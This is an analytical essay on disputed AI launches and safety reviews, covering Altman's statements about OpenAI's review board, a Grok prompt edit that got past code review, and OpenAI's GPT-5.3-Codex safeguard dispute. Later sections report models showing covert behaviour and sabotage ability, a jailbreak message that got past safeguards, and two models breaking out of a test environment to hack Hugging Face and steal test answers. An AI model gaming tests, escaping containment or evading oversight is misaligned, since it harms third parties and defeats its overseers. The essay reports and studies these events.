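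OpenAI published fairly little about ChatGPT's safety at launch. Its announcement described training with human feedback to reduce harmful and untrue answers, and a filter to catch some unsafe content. OpenAI published a system card (a public report of a model's safety tests and safeguards) for GPT-4 the following March, but not for ChatGPT at launch. The measures in the announcement show that people worked on making ChatGPT safer, but not who examined the results or whether anyone had the authority to stop the launch.

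Altman's defenders also point out that GPT-3.5 had already been on the market for eight months. This argument is substantial because OpenAI had seen how real customers used and misused the model, and few laboratory tests are as informative. Andrew Mayne, who had worked at OpenAI, said ChatGPT was a "much more aligned and 'safe' version" of a model already available, and wondered why anyone thought the launch was a big deal.

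But the earlier release of GPT-3.5 does not mean that it had been reviewed. If GPT-4 was the first model eligible for the DSB, GPT-3.5 had not needed its approval either. And if ChatGPT was much safer than the older version, OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour, so the results from the older version did not fully carry over.

ChatGPT also had a wider range of users. OpenAI described its earlier customers as developers and institutions, who used its models through a programming interface, whereas anyone could use ChatGPT by opening a free account. A developer building a product has some idea that a language model invents facts, but a teenager asking for medical advice may not. A risk analysis for ChatGPT therefore needed to consider how the public would use it, even if the underlying model was already largely understood.

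### The research-preview defence

There is good evidence that OpenAI's staff did not see ChatGPT as a major launch. Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that the launch was so low-key that many employees not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise it had happened. Some who did know ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a joke inside the company, and employees put it on laptop stickers.

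The Atlantic published this in November 2023, six months before Toner's podcast, so it wasn't invented to answer her. Altman's posts on launch day also called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release", according to Willison. It would be unfair to judge what he told the board as if he had known how successful ChatGPT would be.

The detail about safety staff is less damning than it sounds because it applies to people who were not working on the launch, and other safety staff may have tested ChatGPT beforehand. Still, it suggests that OpenAI did not routinely tell all its safety staff about upcoming products, which would have been useful even for a minor release.

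OpenAI's executives took the decision to release ChatGPT seriously. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting discussing it a few weeks before the launch. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day*, he said that Altman likes to move quickly between topics, so spending that long on one "meant it was important". Some doubted whether the project was worth the company's time, which fits the idea that they expected a modest result. Others were unsure that releasing it was "the right thing to do".

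Lightcap's account seriously weakens the claim that the launch was too trivial to mention to the directors. Even if the executives reasonably expected a small audience, they found the release important enough to argue about for a whole meeting, which gave them something to tell the directors.

Money may also have made the launch more important. In a filing that Heath quotes, Musk's lawyers state that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to reach $100 million in revenue before it would commit another $10 billion, and that negotiations over that investment began in the summer of 2022. They mention the release of ChatGPT directly after this, implying that it was a bid for revenue. But ChatGPT was free and staff expected at most 100,000 people to try it, so it would have been an odd way to raise $100 million.

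The failure to foresee ChatGPT's success at least partly explains why the board was not notified. It also shows why a duty to notify the board cannot depend on how popular managers expect a product to be. Even the most optimistic guess in the betting pool, made among employees who knew about the product, was too low by a factor of ten. A rule requiring them to report only the launches they expected to be big would not have covered ChatGPT.

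Such a rule would also leave the decision with the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to oversee. And a model's popularity is a poor measure of its danger, since a model that helps a handful of people attack a power grid could do far more harm than one that a million people use to write poems.

A workable duty to give notice would depend on facts that managers know before the launch, such as whether the model has changed or whether a new group of people will be able to use it. ChatGPT met both conditions. The current *Preparedness Framework* has a similar rule for safety testing, which applies to significant changes regardless of the expected audience. A notice rule like this would produce some unimportant emails about products that fail, but that seems acceptable if people also hear about the ones that succeed.

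### Which kind of failure was it?

The evidence suggests that OpenAI failed to inform its governing board about the launch. It does not establish that OpenAI skipped a required review, because no known rule required the directors to know about the launch or consent to it, and the DSB's approval was probably not needed.

Someone at OpenAI may have decided that ChatGPT fell below the DSB's threshold. That would be a claimed exemption, and nobody has shown that it was wrong. There is no evidence that Altman or anyone else told directors that reviewers had cleared ChatGPT, so the case differs from the later dispute over GPT-4 features. Lightcap described doubts about the launch among the company's leaders, not objections from the model's testers, so the executives' debate doesn't show that they rushed or overruled a safety review.

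Two kinds of document could change this assessment. A DSB record from 2022 that listed GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT as eligible would contradict OpenAI's later statement, and launching without approval would then have been a breach. A board resolution or minutes from before 30 November 2022 showing that the board had told Altman to report new releases would mean he broke an instruction when he left the directors to find out from Twitter.

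## Were GPT-4 features and GPT-4 Turbo wrongly said to be cleared or exempt?

Two further complaints about Altman concern what he said about safety reviews. In late 2022 he reportedly told OpenAI's board that the DSB had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. In 2023 he reportedly told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go to the DSB. There is fairly good evidence that he made both statements, but very little that OpenAI then launched anything without review. Murati, the main witness on GPT-4 Turbo, testified that she made sure the model was reviewed.

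### Three additions to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, reports this in her 2025 book about Altman, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from it.

Toner found out by asking for documentation, according to Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker investigation. In a thread quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow wrote that she discovered "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. The two accounts are consistent if the one approved enhancement was the least controversial. Both could have come from Toner, though, so they may not be independent. She had already said in 2024 that Altman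 gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", as Silicon UK reported.

In a deposition, a lawyer asked Tasha McCauley, who was on the board at the time, whether one reason for firing Altman was his "representation" that the safety board had approved all three enhancements. "Yes, that was a factor," she replied, in the transcript Heath published. Her answer is good evidence that Altman made the claim and that the directors came to distrust it. It is weaker evidence of what the DSB had decided. Establishing that depends on the documents Toner obtained.

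"Not approved" is also ambiguous, since the DSB may have rejected two of the enhancements, postponed a decision or never received the paperwork. Altman's statement would have been wrong in each case, but much worse if reviewers had objected and he had hidden their objection from the directors. If the reviews were unfinished, he may have been treating approval as a formality. A subordinate may also have given him bad information. Even so, he should have checked before telling the directors that three controversial features had passed a safety review.

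The features are harder to identify. The summaries of Hagey's and Farrow's accounts do not specify them, and the lawyer questioning McCauley called them only "the three enhancements". OpenAI extended GPT-4 several times in 2023, for example with plug-ins that let it use outside services and the ability to interpret images. Either could have worried reviewers the previous winter, but connecting them to the three enhancements would be guesswork.

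There is no public evidence that OpenAI released any of the three features without approval. A feature that lacked approval in the winter of 2022 could have received it before GPT-4 came out the following March, or OpenAI could have dropped it. In the published exchange, the lawyer asked McCauley about Altman's statement, not about a release, although an unapproved release would have been more damaging. The episode is best described as a false report of approval that a director caught.

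### What Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023 at DevDay, its first developer conference. It was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that accepted much longer prompts, up to about 300 pages. It had knowledge of events up to April 2023, according to Platformer's *How OpenAI is building a path toward AI agents*.

Before the launch, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her account of what followed, from a video deposition that the jury in Musk's lawsuit saw on 6 May 2026.

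Murati checked Altman's claim with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel. She testified that there was "misalignment" between the two men, and that she had confirmed that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure that the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she answered "No".

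Peters did not name the model, but other testimony identifies it. In the deposition transcript that Heath published, a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's false account of the legal department's advice on GPT-4 Turbo was one reason for his firing, and she said yes.

Murati's words leave some doubt about what Kwon told her. He may have said that he had never given an opinion, that he had given a more cautious one, or that the model did need review. Hagey's version is more definite. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* reports that, according to Hagey, Altman made the claim in a Slack message and the lawyer told Murati he had never said that. If that is right, Altman cited an opinion the lawyer denied giving, which goes beyond exaggerating a hesitant one.

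Another possible explanation is that Altman spoke to a different lawyer. In that case, Altman's report that "legal" had given the opinion and Kwon's denial that he had given it could both be true. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy touched on this when she asked Ilya Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was still general counsel at the time, and he did not remember. But in Hagey's account, Murati went back to the same lawyer Altman had cited, which makes a mix-up unlikely.

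### How much of the evidence comes from Murati

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, made the Turbo dispute part of the case for firing Altman. In autumn 2023 he wrote a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". A reader could take the memo as a second, senior source for Murati's story.

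In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that every screenshot in that section came from Murati, so it was not a second source. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. When Eddy asked if he knew whether Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman, Sutskever answered, "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it."

Eddy then asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. Sutskever did not know, and he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, adding that he had thought he knew at the time, based on secondhand knowledge. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

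This is a serious concession about the quality of the memo, but Sutskever did not withdraw the accusation. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He still thought secondhand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation". It is unclear whether the directors investigated further before they fired Altman. The memo suggested people for them to talk to, but Sutskever did not remember discussing this with them.

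McCauley's evidence on GPT-4 Turbo comes from the same source. When the lawyer asked her about the claim, she answered, "Yes, that — that we saw screenshots to that effect." The accounts of Murati, Sutskever and McCauley therefore all rest on Murati's word and her screenshots.

If the Slack message in the screenshots is genuine, it is Altman's own statement from the time, so readers don't have to rely on Murati's memory of what he told her. The evidence for what Kwon said is weaker because it comes mostly from Murati's and Hagey's accounts.

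Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has an interest in how the public sees Altman, but not all of her testimony was critical of him. She wanted him to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him, Khaleej Times reported. She also criticised how they removed him. And she swore that she had sent GPT-4 Turbo to the DSB, which is OpenAI's best answer to the charge of a skipped review.

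### Did GPT-4 Turbo launch without review?

On 7 May 2026, the day after the jury watched Murati's deposition, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to The Mendocino Voice, Molo contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

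Schizer had no knowledge of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo. Molo asked him to assume a set of facts and say what they would mean for a nonprofit board if Molo proved them. Another of his answers, quoted by TechCrunch, was also conditional: "if something needs to be subject to safety review, it needs to happen." He was paid $1,500 an hour as a witness and estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far. His fee is a reason for caution about his opinions on governance, but it has no bearing on whether the DSB reviewed the model, because he gave no evidence about that.

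Molo's contention and Murati's testimony contradict each other on the main point. Both could be partly right if the DSB started its review before the launch and finished afterwards, or if OpenAI let some customers try the model early, but nothing public supports either possibility. The sworn account of the executive who says she arranged the review is much better evidence than a lawyer's assumption.

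The story that OpenAI skipped the review was already circulating before the trial. In 2025 the blogger Zvi discussed Hagey's excerpt in *OpenAI #12* and wrote that the "decision not to go through the safety board here was not crazy", treating the bypass as fact. The mistake is easy to make, because a reader who learns that Altman falsely claimed an exemption is likely to assume that OpenAI skipped the review.

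By Murati's account, GPT-4 Turbo could have skipped the DSB if she had believed Altman's statement, but it went to the DSB because she checked. The DSB's decision and its date are not public. If the review ended with approval before 6 November 2023, the process worked in the end, but it worked because one executive was suspicious enough to ask a colleague, which a company cannot count on.

The part of Schizer's opinion about honesty would hold even if the bypass never happened. He told the jury that Altman's failure to give the board complete and reliable information was unacceptable in itself. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but its verdict on Musk's claims did not settle who was right about GPT-4 Turbo.

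### What Altman, OpenAI and Murati have said about it

Altman has defended his honesty in general terms, but he does not appear to have publicly given a specific answer about the Slack message or the three enhancements. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said under cross-examination on 12 May 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers had cited testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner against him.

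Kwon does not appear to have publicly given his own account either. He could probably settle most of the dispute, since he knows whether he gave an opinion on GPT-4 Turbo and what it was. But he still works at OpenAI, as its chief strategy officer, and would be contradicting either his chief executive or a former colleague who has testified under oath.

Windows Central reported that OpenAI answered Toner's complaints in 2024 by pointing to its chairman's statement about the firing, but that statement does not address whether Altman misreported a legal opinion. Eddy's questions to Sutskever better indicate how OpenAI would answer. She asked whether the model had gone through the DSB and whether Altman had opposed sending it there, which suggests a defence that the review took place and that he never tried to stop it. Her questions are not evidence for either claim, although Murati's testimony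 supports the claim that the review took place.

Such a defence would be a good answer to Molo but only a partial answer to Murati, because Altman could have been willing to send the model to the DSB and still have told her something untrue about the lawyers.

Murati testified that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and she did not present the dispute as a safety scandal. She said she had wanted him to lead "with clarity" and stop undermining her ability to do her job. She was concerned that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. When asked whether by autumn 2023 she saw him as candid and truthful with her, she paused for a long time and replied, "not always", according to a reporter's notes quoted by Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

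Murati's description limits what the Turbo episode can prove, because she did not testify that the model was dangerous or that Altman wanted to release something unsafe. Her description is still compatible with a real safety problem. In a company where reviews depend on executives telling one another what reviewers and lawyers have said, a chief executive who gives different people different answers weakens those reviews, whatever his motive. Murati seems to see a wider issue as well. She told The New Yorker that "we need institutions worthy of the power they wield", and that she stood by what she had shared with the board.

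### When does a changed model need a new review?

The dispute about Altman's honesty involves a technical question that would have come up anyway: whether GPT-4 Turbo was a new model or a faster version of GPT-4. The DSB had to approve a new model before launch. But it had presumably reviewed GPT-4 by late 2023, so a second review might have been a waste of time if Turbo was the same model made faster.

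The name alone doesn't show how much a model has changed, because developers can speed up a model in very different ways. The simplest way is to run the same weights on better hardware or more efficient software, which should leave the model's answers almost unchanged. A developer can also compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits or by removing parts that contribute little. Or it can train a smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may have a similar name and test scores, but its weights are entirely different.

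OpenAI has not explained how it made GPT-4 Turbo. The original GPT-4's knowledge mostly ended in September 2021 and GPT-4 Turbo's ran to April 2023, so OpenAI must have trained it on newer text, not just run it on better hardware. GPT-4 Turbo therefore had different weights from the model the DSB had reviewed.

Different weights do not automatically make a model more dangerous. A good argument for an exemption is that the DSB's thresholds concerned capability, and a model built to be cheap and fast may be no more capable than the original. If GPT-4 could not seriously help someone build a biological weapon, a slightly less powerful copy probably could not either. A DSB that had to repeat its full review for every update would also have less time for really new models.

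But a review covers a model's safeguards as well as its abilities, and safeguards are easier to damage. A model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and later training or compression can weaken those refusals without lowering its scores on ordinary tasks. Longer prompts also let an attacker include hundreds of pages of examples of a chatbot obeying harmful requests, and the model may continue the pattern. Tests of GPT-4 with short prompts would not have found this weakness. Lower prices also make it cheaper to produce spam or fraudulent messages in bulk.

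Engineers cannot reliably predict which of these problems a change will cause. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. If she is right, a developer can learn whether a variant has kept the original's safeguards only by testing it, so even justifying an exemption requires some testing.

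A sensible rule would make the review proportionate to the change, which would have suited GPT-4 Turbo well. Staff could rerun the original safety tests on the new version, add tests for whatever is different, such as very long prompts, and give reviewers a comparison. If the results matched, approval could take a day or two; otherwise, the model would get a full review.

The rules the two companies described were less flexible. OpenAI had told the UK government, eleven days before it announced GPT-4 Turbo, that deployments above the capability threshold needed the DSB's approval. GPT-4 was above the threshold, and if OpenAI expected customers to use GPT-4 Turbo in its place, the new model almost certainly was too. On a plain reading, the DSB had to approve its deployment unless the agreement counted the two as a single model.

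The DSB evidently considered the three disputed GPT-4 enhancements separately, because it had approved only one of them. That makes it harder to argue that the DSB looked only at entirely new models. The evidence is imperfect, since OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 in the winter of 2022 and the enhancements may have been part of the model's first review.

If additions did count, the same question applied to GPTs, which OpenAI announced at DevDay alongside GPT-4 Turbo. GPTs were customised versions of ChatGPT that could draw on uploaded files and take actions on other companies' platforms. In one demonstration, ChatGPT mocked up a poster in the design app Canva. Letting a chatbot act in other services makes kinds of harm possible that making it faster does not, so the case for reviewing GPTs was at least as strong as the case for reviewing GPT-4 Turbo. It is not publicly known whether GPTs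 were reviewed.

Lawyers had a legitimate role in these decisions because the DSB was based on an agreement between two companies, which someone had to interpret. Kwon could have said whether the agreement covered modified models, but he could not have known from its text whether GPT-4 Turbo still refused the requests that GPT-4 refused. OpenAI's lawyers also could not have waived a joint review on Microsoft's behalf. Under OpenAI's current framework, doubtful cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, which sees the test results.

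Neither company has published the agreement's terms for modified models. If those terms exempted them, Altman could have been right that GPT-4 Turbo needed no review and still have misreported who told him so.

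## Which later launches are said to have broken the developer's own rules?

Outsiders know the DSB's rules mainly from two short statements to the UK government, so they can seldom say exactly what the board required of a launch in 2022 or 2023. Launches became easier to check once developers published their own safety frameworks. Critics have since accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of launching models in breach of their published rules and pledges. The companies have usually replied that the rule did not apply to the model, and Altman reportedly told Murati the same about GPT-4 Turbo. Only xAI has admitted that somebody evaded a review, and that review covered a change to a chatbot already in use.

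### The Grok prompt change

Musk's company xAI offers its chatbot Grok on his social network X, where users can ask it to reply to posts. Grok receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, along with each user's question. An engineer can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and the change can affect every later answer.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X. Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans in reply to questions on other subjects. In a statement published by VentureBeat, xAI said the change required Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", which violated its internal policies. It also said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

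In a code review, a second engineer normally reads a proposed change and approves it before it goes live. This catches mistakes and stops one person from changing a product alone. It does not test a model for dangerous abilities, but a reviewer would probably have questioned a new instruction about South Africa added in the middle of the night. xAI has not said how many approvals its process required or how the employee got around it. It also did not name the employee or publish the wording of the edit.

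xAI then announced new controls. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on each change. It promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Newsday found among the published instructions that Grok should be "extremely skeptical" and should not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

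Of these controls, the extra checks matter most, because they could stop an edit before it reaches users. Publication helps outsiders notice a bad instruction only if the published prompt is the one xAI is running. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025), which was a reason to doubt that it would fix the problem. The Decoder also reported that Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not made clear whether the May edit was responsible.

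The edit bypassed xAI's rules for changing a live product, because company policy required a review and the edit went live without one. xAI had launched the model earlier and did not alter its weights that night, and the missing step was a code review, not a safety review. xAI says the employee acted without its permission, whereas in the other cases the developer itself decided to launch.

The distinction would have meant little to users, whose chatbot suddenly behaved differently. Most safety frameworks would not cover a change like this. OpenAI's, for example, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a political instruction in a prompt would fall far below that.

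### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding, including long tasks, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of the company's three hacking tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on a computer network, the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

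If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, the *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to protect it from theft and to guard against misuse by customers before releasing it. The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging safety research. If such a model is also good at hacking and many employees use it in their work, it has the skill and access to do serious damage inside the company.

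The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, alleged within days of the launch that OpenAI had not put these misalignment safeguards in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI argues that the standard for misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, and does not claim to have met it. It wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability.

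The framework offers some support for this. Its table of duties lists the risk in one column and the safeguards in another, and the risk column uses the phrase "in conjunction with" to describe how a model might escape OpenAI's monitoring. If that danger exists only when a model is both a skilled hacker and highly autonomous, it makes sense to require the safeguards only then. A separate table names a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High. OpenAI would have had less need to include this if a High cyber rating were enough by itself, although that table also covers models rated High in other areas, such as biology.

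Critics point out that the safeguards column, which says what OpenAI must do, contains no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger thezvi agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, concluding that OpenAI had violated its framework. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the matter and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

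The best evidence that the clause was ambiguous comes from a critic who wrote long before the dispute. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025 when the new version came out, said that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. A footnote added that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. The post calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety", so its author was unlikely to be making excuses for the company.

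This supports OpenAI's reading of the clause but weakens its position on timing, because an outside reader had publicly pointed out the problem ten months before the launch and OpenAI could have corrected the wording at any point. By waiting to explain the rule until it needed an exemption, OpenAI made it harder to persuade people that this was always the meaning. The Midas Project similarly argues that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

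On the wording alone, the critics have the better case, because a duty written without conditions normally applies in all cases. But the question is closer than either Calvin or thezvi acknowledges.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex have long-range autonomy?

Under OpenAI's reading of its rules, the launch complied only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no robust test for this. It relied on proxies, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgement of experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

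Outside testers produced mixed evidence. The model completed none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, it "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages" or to adapt when its early assumptions proved wrong. But testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

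Irregular's result is closer to the framework's criterion, because long-range autonomy means completing a task such as a cyberattack without human direction. The government's experts used the model to look for software bugs, and the system card does not specify how much they guided it. Still, a model that can work productively for tens of hours has at least part of that ability. In the card, OpenAI itself credits the model with "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated network attacks.

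Thezvi raises a more serious objection. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It could not rule out long-range autonomy either, yet it treated the model as if it lacked that ability. If uncertainty is a reason for caution in one case, it should be in the other. OpenAI could answer that the model exceeded no autonomy threshold because, unlike for cybersecurity, the company has not yet set one. That is accurate, but it means the company was relying on an exemption without a reliable way to check whether it applied.

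The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a developer can use to show that it has dealt with misalignment. OpenAI could have accepted that the clause applied, written a report arguing that GPT-5.3-Codex was too limited to cause severe harm by itself, and let the Safety Advisory Group judge the evidence. It instead decided that no report was due, so it did not have to make that argument to the standard such a report requires.

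OpenAI might have struggled to rely on other safeguards. It had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, but the system reviewed the model's activity afterwards and could not block actions as they happened. The company conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, but thought it gave some evidence that the model had little tendency to misbehave. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, likewise found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour. It also found that the model was better able to sabotage research than earlier models.

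### What rule would OpenAI have broken?

The disputed clause concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, although news coverage presented the dispute as one about a release. Selling access to customers required safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had these, and the system card records that the Safety Advisory Group found them sufficient. The UK's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to find a single message that could often get past them, but reviewers examined the safeguards and accepted the remaining risk, which the framework allows.

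If the critics are right, the breach may have begun before launch day, because OpenAI was already running the model internally. Its developers said the Codex team had used early versions to debug the model's training. Whether this counts as "large-scale" depends on how many people used it and for what, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The case is best described as a claimed exemption from one safeguard. It gives no reason to think OpenAI launched the model without reviewing it.

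The allegation was potentially a legal matter because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, required large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". As of 10 February, the California attorney general's office had told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not comment on any investigation, or confirm or deny that there was one. This is a standard reply and doesn't indicate the office's view of the complaint.

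OpenAI has since made the *Frontier Governance Framework* its framework under the California law, as it states in that document. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". A future breach of the disputed clause could therefore break OpenAI's promise without necessarily violating California law.

### The same clause after the Hugging Face breach

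In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. They reportedly worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*).

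Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, immediately returned to the February dispute. OpenAI had said that the safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy, and these models seemed to have it, so Johnston asked, "so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 High for cybersecurity, so even on the company's own reading, the clause would apply if the model had that degree of autonomy. The unreleased model may have done most of the work, in which case the breach is weaker evidence about GPT-5.6.

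Some experts went further and argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed on a plain reading of the definition, but pointed out that it refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which the attack may not have demonstrated. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the rating. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee.

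The incident happened during testing, so it was not a launch without review. But it came only five months after OpenAI's February defence, and it weakened the assumption behind that defence, that a highly autonomous hacking model was a problem for later.

### Launches without a public safety report

Other complaints are that developers published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 but did not publish the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) until 16 April, 22 days later. In the meantime, people were using the model, which the card described as Google's "most advanced model for complex tasks", with no public account of its safety tests.

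Critics argued that this broke several voluntary promises. In 2023 Google signed commitments at the White House and an international code of conduct, and in 2024 it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The White House commitments included a public report on each significant new model but set no deadline. The Seoul commitments also called for companies to explain whether outsiders, such as governments, took part in assessing their models. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google would not say whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to government evaluators in the US or UK, and suggested that this might be a separate breach.

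Google called the suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate", Fortune reported. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google said it publishes technical reports only for models that have moved beyond the experimental stage. In the April card, Google promised a detailed report once the 2.5 series became generally available, which happened in June. The card was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called its information on safety testing "meager".

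In August 2025, after the delay had ended, a group of British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, of a "breach of trust" over it. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute, Fortune reported.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its late card, and did not plan a safety report for it. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own system card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). But OpenAI also said the new model outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming.

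It is hard to identify a rule that OpenAI broke by launching GPT-4.1 as it did. OpenAI normally published a system card with its releases, but that practice was less binding than a promise. The current *Preparedness Framework* promises to publish test results for "major deployments", which it does not define. It is also dated 15 April, the day after the launch, so it could not have governed the decision to release GPT-4.1. The White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any then available, which GPT-4.1 probably was not. OpenAI's explanation may well be correct, but it would be more convincing if the company had published a definition of "frontier model" beforehand.

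xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and presented it as the most intelligent model in the world, so it could hardly say that the model was not at the frontier. It published no safety report at the time. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission publicly, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI's model card is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Like Google, xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but it had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework and was working from a draft. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, describes that draft as consisting largely of placeholders.

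### What a missing report proves

A company that promises to publish a report and does not has broken its promise, but it may still have reviewed the model. The staff may have finished every test before launch and still been writing up the results, or lawyers may have held up publication. The testing may also have been unfinished. The public cannot tell which of these happened from the missing report alone.

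There is reasonable evidence that Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company said in April that it had done so before release. The AI Agent Index, a database of what developers disclose about their AI agents, lists Google DeepMind's conclusions that the model did not cross the company's danger thresholds for autonomy or deceptive reasoning. These conclusions are specific, and a company would take a large risk by inventing them.

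But they do not show when the tests finished. Google published its results after the launch and kept updating the model during those months, so some of the results may concern a later version. In August, Google stated that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5, but it did not say whether this happened before 25 March. For Grok 4, the public had only Hendrycks's statement until the card came out. In both cases, the fairest conclusion is that the company reviewed the model in some way and that outsiders could not tell whether it did so in time.

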